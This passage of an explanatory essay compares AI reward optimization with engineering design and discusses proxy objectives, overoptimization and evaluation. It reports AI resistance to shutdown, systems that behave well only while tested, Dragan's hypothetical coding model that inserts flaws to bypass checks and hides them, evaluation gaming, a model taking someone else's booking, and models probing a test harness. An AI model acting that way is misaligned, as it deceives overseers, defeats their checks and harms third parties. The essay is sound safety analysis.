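Combining the two versions gives the strongest result. At each stage, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others fixed. Starting from 1, 1, 7 and 7, the system might first trade diversity against revenue. Their squares add up to 50, so the best division is 5 and 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. Likewise, trading well-being against engagement quality raises it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process reaches the best possible state if returns diminish smoothly and the compactness condition holds.

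Neth replies that these methods need measurements people may not have. To choose the right attributes, a designer must know the sensitivity of each one, which means measuring true utility. It is also difficult to hold an attribute fixed if nobody can measure it. People use proxies because these measurements are hard to make, and a designer who had them could optimize the true objective directly.

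Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which is to optimize the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. In the recommender example, people following the rule would stop the system when all four attributes reached 5. If they noticed the decline only after revenue and quality had reached 7, utility would already have fallen back to its starting value of 16.

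Neth acknowledges that delays like this are a serious problem. Utility might also fall from the start, or fall for unrelated reasons while the system is helping. Institutions may have reasons to keep optimizing after the proxy has failed, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth thinks that making systems accept shutdown is probably easier than finding a perfect proxy for every state of the world.

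In practice, developers update objectives between training runs. Wolf and colleagues repeatedly collected new comparisons, which reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. They found that the most robust method was to restart from the original language model in each round. This gave up some flexibility but discarded whatever the model had learned from the earlier, worse reward. *RubricArmor* intervenes earlier, repairing faults in a checklist before reinforcement learning begins. The new checklist groups, also a repair made after a bad result, recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in ordinary training. This is a useful gain, but smaller than engineers usually achieved by correcting an airfoil.

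### Known conditions and trusted physics

The difference arises partly because engineers know roughly what range of uses an aircraft will have. Kenway and Martins could evaluate a finished design across that range and find where it was weak. Nobody can do the same for an AI system that accepts any text and can act on the internet.

In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes several ways in which an AI system's use can differ from its training. The system may work for longer, enter new situations or learn something that changes which action is best. It may then encounter something harmful that training never included and so never penalized, or much more of something that was good in small amounts, such as persuasion or emojis.

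The peaked objective from earlier shows how large the error can be in the last case. Suppose people value an amount x of some ingredient in an answer at x(6 − x), but training contains only answers with x between 0 and 1. The straight line 5x is exact at both ends of that range and close in between. At x = 10 it predicts 50, while the true value is −40. An engineer who had tested a wing only at low speed would have a similar problem, but would know which higher speeds to test.

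Engineers can also check designs against physical laws, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. Adler and colleagues could check airfoils designed with one flow solver by using another solver that modeled shocks. A developer who doubts a reward model often has only another model or a person to consult. When Afrin and Shihab compared two independent judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Because the judges tended to rank answers to the open-ended prompts in opposite orders, agreement with either judge would have been little evidence that a reward model was right.

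This difference depends on the task. A program can check an answer to a math problem or run tests on code, and those checks can be as reliable as physics for the property they cover. Engineers' simulations were not always reliable either. For example, some overestimated the stiffness of checkerboard designs.

Finished engineering designs are also easier to inspect than neural networks. Drela could see the bumps on an airfoil and relate each one to a flight condition, but developers cannot tell from a network's parameters what it will do on an unfamiliar task. Networks are easier to test, though. Every dome or shell has slightly different flaws, while copies of a network are identical. Developers can also run a network thousands of times without wearing it out, but they lack a good way to choose the tests.

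### Systems that respond to tests

An airfoil behaves the same way in a wind tunnel whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI system could recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. *Embedded Agency* explains that a system working against its designers would have a reason to wait until testing was over, and that such a system might not appear until optimization was powerful enough to produce it. Good results from weak systems or early tests would then be poor evidence about later behavior, and adding more tests of the same kind would not help.

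Dragan gives a hypothetical example of a coding model whose training rewards changes that programmers accept. The model learns to get changes accepted, which is nearly the same as writing good code while people check each change. Later, its developers give it more freedom to run experiments, and the best way to get many changes accepted becomes inserting a flaw that lets the model bypass the checks. If the model can also predict that people would object, hiding its actions helps it get more changes accepted.

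Dragan argues that a model that did not know its goal was wrong would be less dangerous, because it would not hide its actions and people could correct it. The argument also requires a model that pursues a goal coherently in new situations, which training does not necessarily produce. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

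Optimization can undermine a test even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone. Dragan mentions research in which human feedback made a model's answers harder to evaluate, so they looked better to evaluators while its real performance fell. In another example, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the model replaces someone else's booking. The user sees only the reservation and approves. Drela's optimizer could exploit errors in a flow calculation, but it could not make a wind tunnel less accurate. The models that probed the UK AI Security Institute's testing software were trying to do something closer to making the test itself less accurate.

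### Qualities that nobody listed

AI also has an advantage over engineering optimization. A drag coefficient contains no information about pitching moment or ease of construction, so Drela had to discover each missing requirement and write it down. People who compare two AI answers judge each as a whole, so their choices can reflect accuracy, tact and many other qualities that nobody has listed. A reward model trained on those choices may learn some of these qualities.

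Language models also learn a lot about human preferences before anyone gives them an objective. Dragan once worried that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards, because nobody had told it that people value such things. Dragan no longer expects that mistake, because a model like Google's Gemini can tell that the person probably wants to keep the house of cards.

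The KL penalty is more useful than its engineering counterparts because keeping a model close to a reference model can preserve qualities that nobody thought to include in the reward. Drela's constraints similarly preserved the DAE-11's thickness, but Drela had to choose each constraint.

A model can know what people want without having it as a training objective. Dragan considers it promising to ask the model what people want, but at the time of the talk, the answers were inconsistent. One model was asked whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if improving their lives were too costly. It said no when it had to explain its answer, but yes when it could answer only yes or no. An optimizer could exploit such inconsistencies as it does any other error in a proxy.

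Dragan's preferred remedy is to keep the system uncertain about the reward. If the system has learned only that a little persuasion is good, it should treat the value of a lot of persuasion as unknown. This is the same idea as the pessimistic estimates above, and it could prevent the error in the example with x = 10. It would not correct feedback that is wrong in a consistent direction, such as approval of the stolen restaurant booking, because more such feedback would only make the system more confident.
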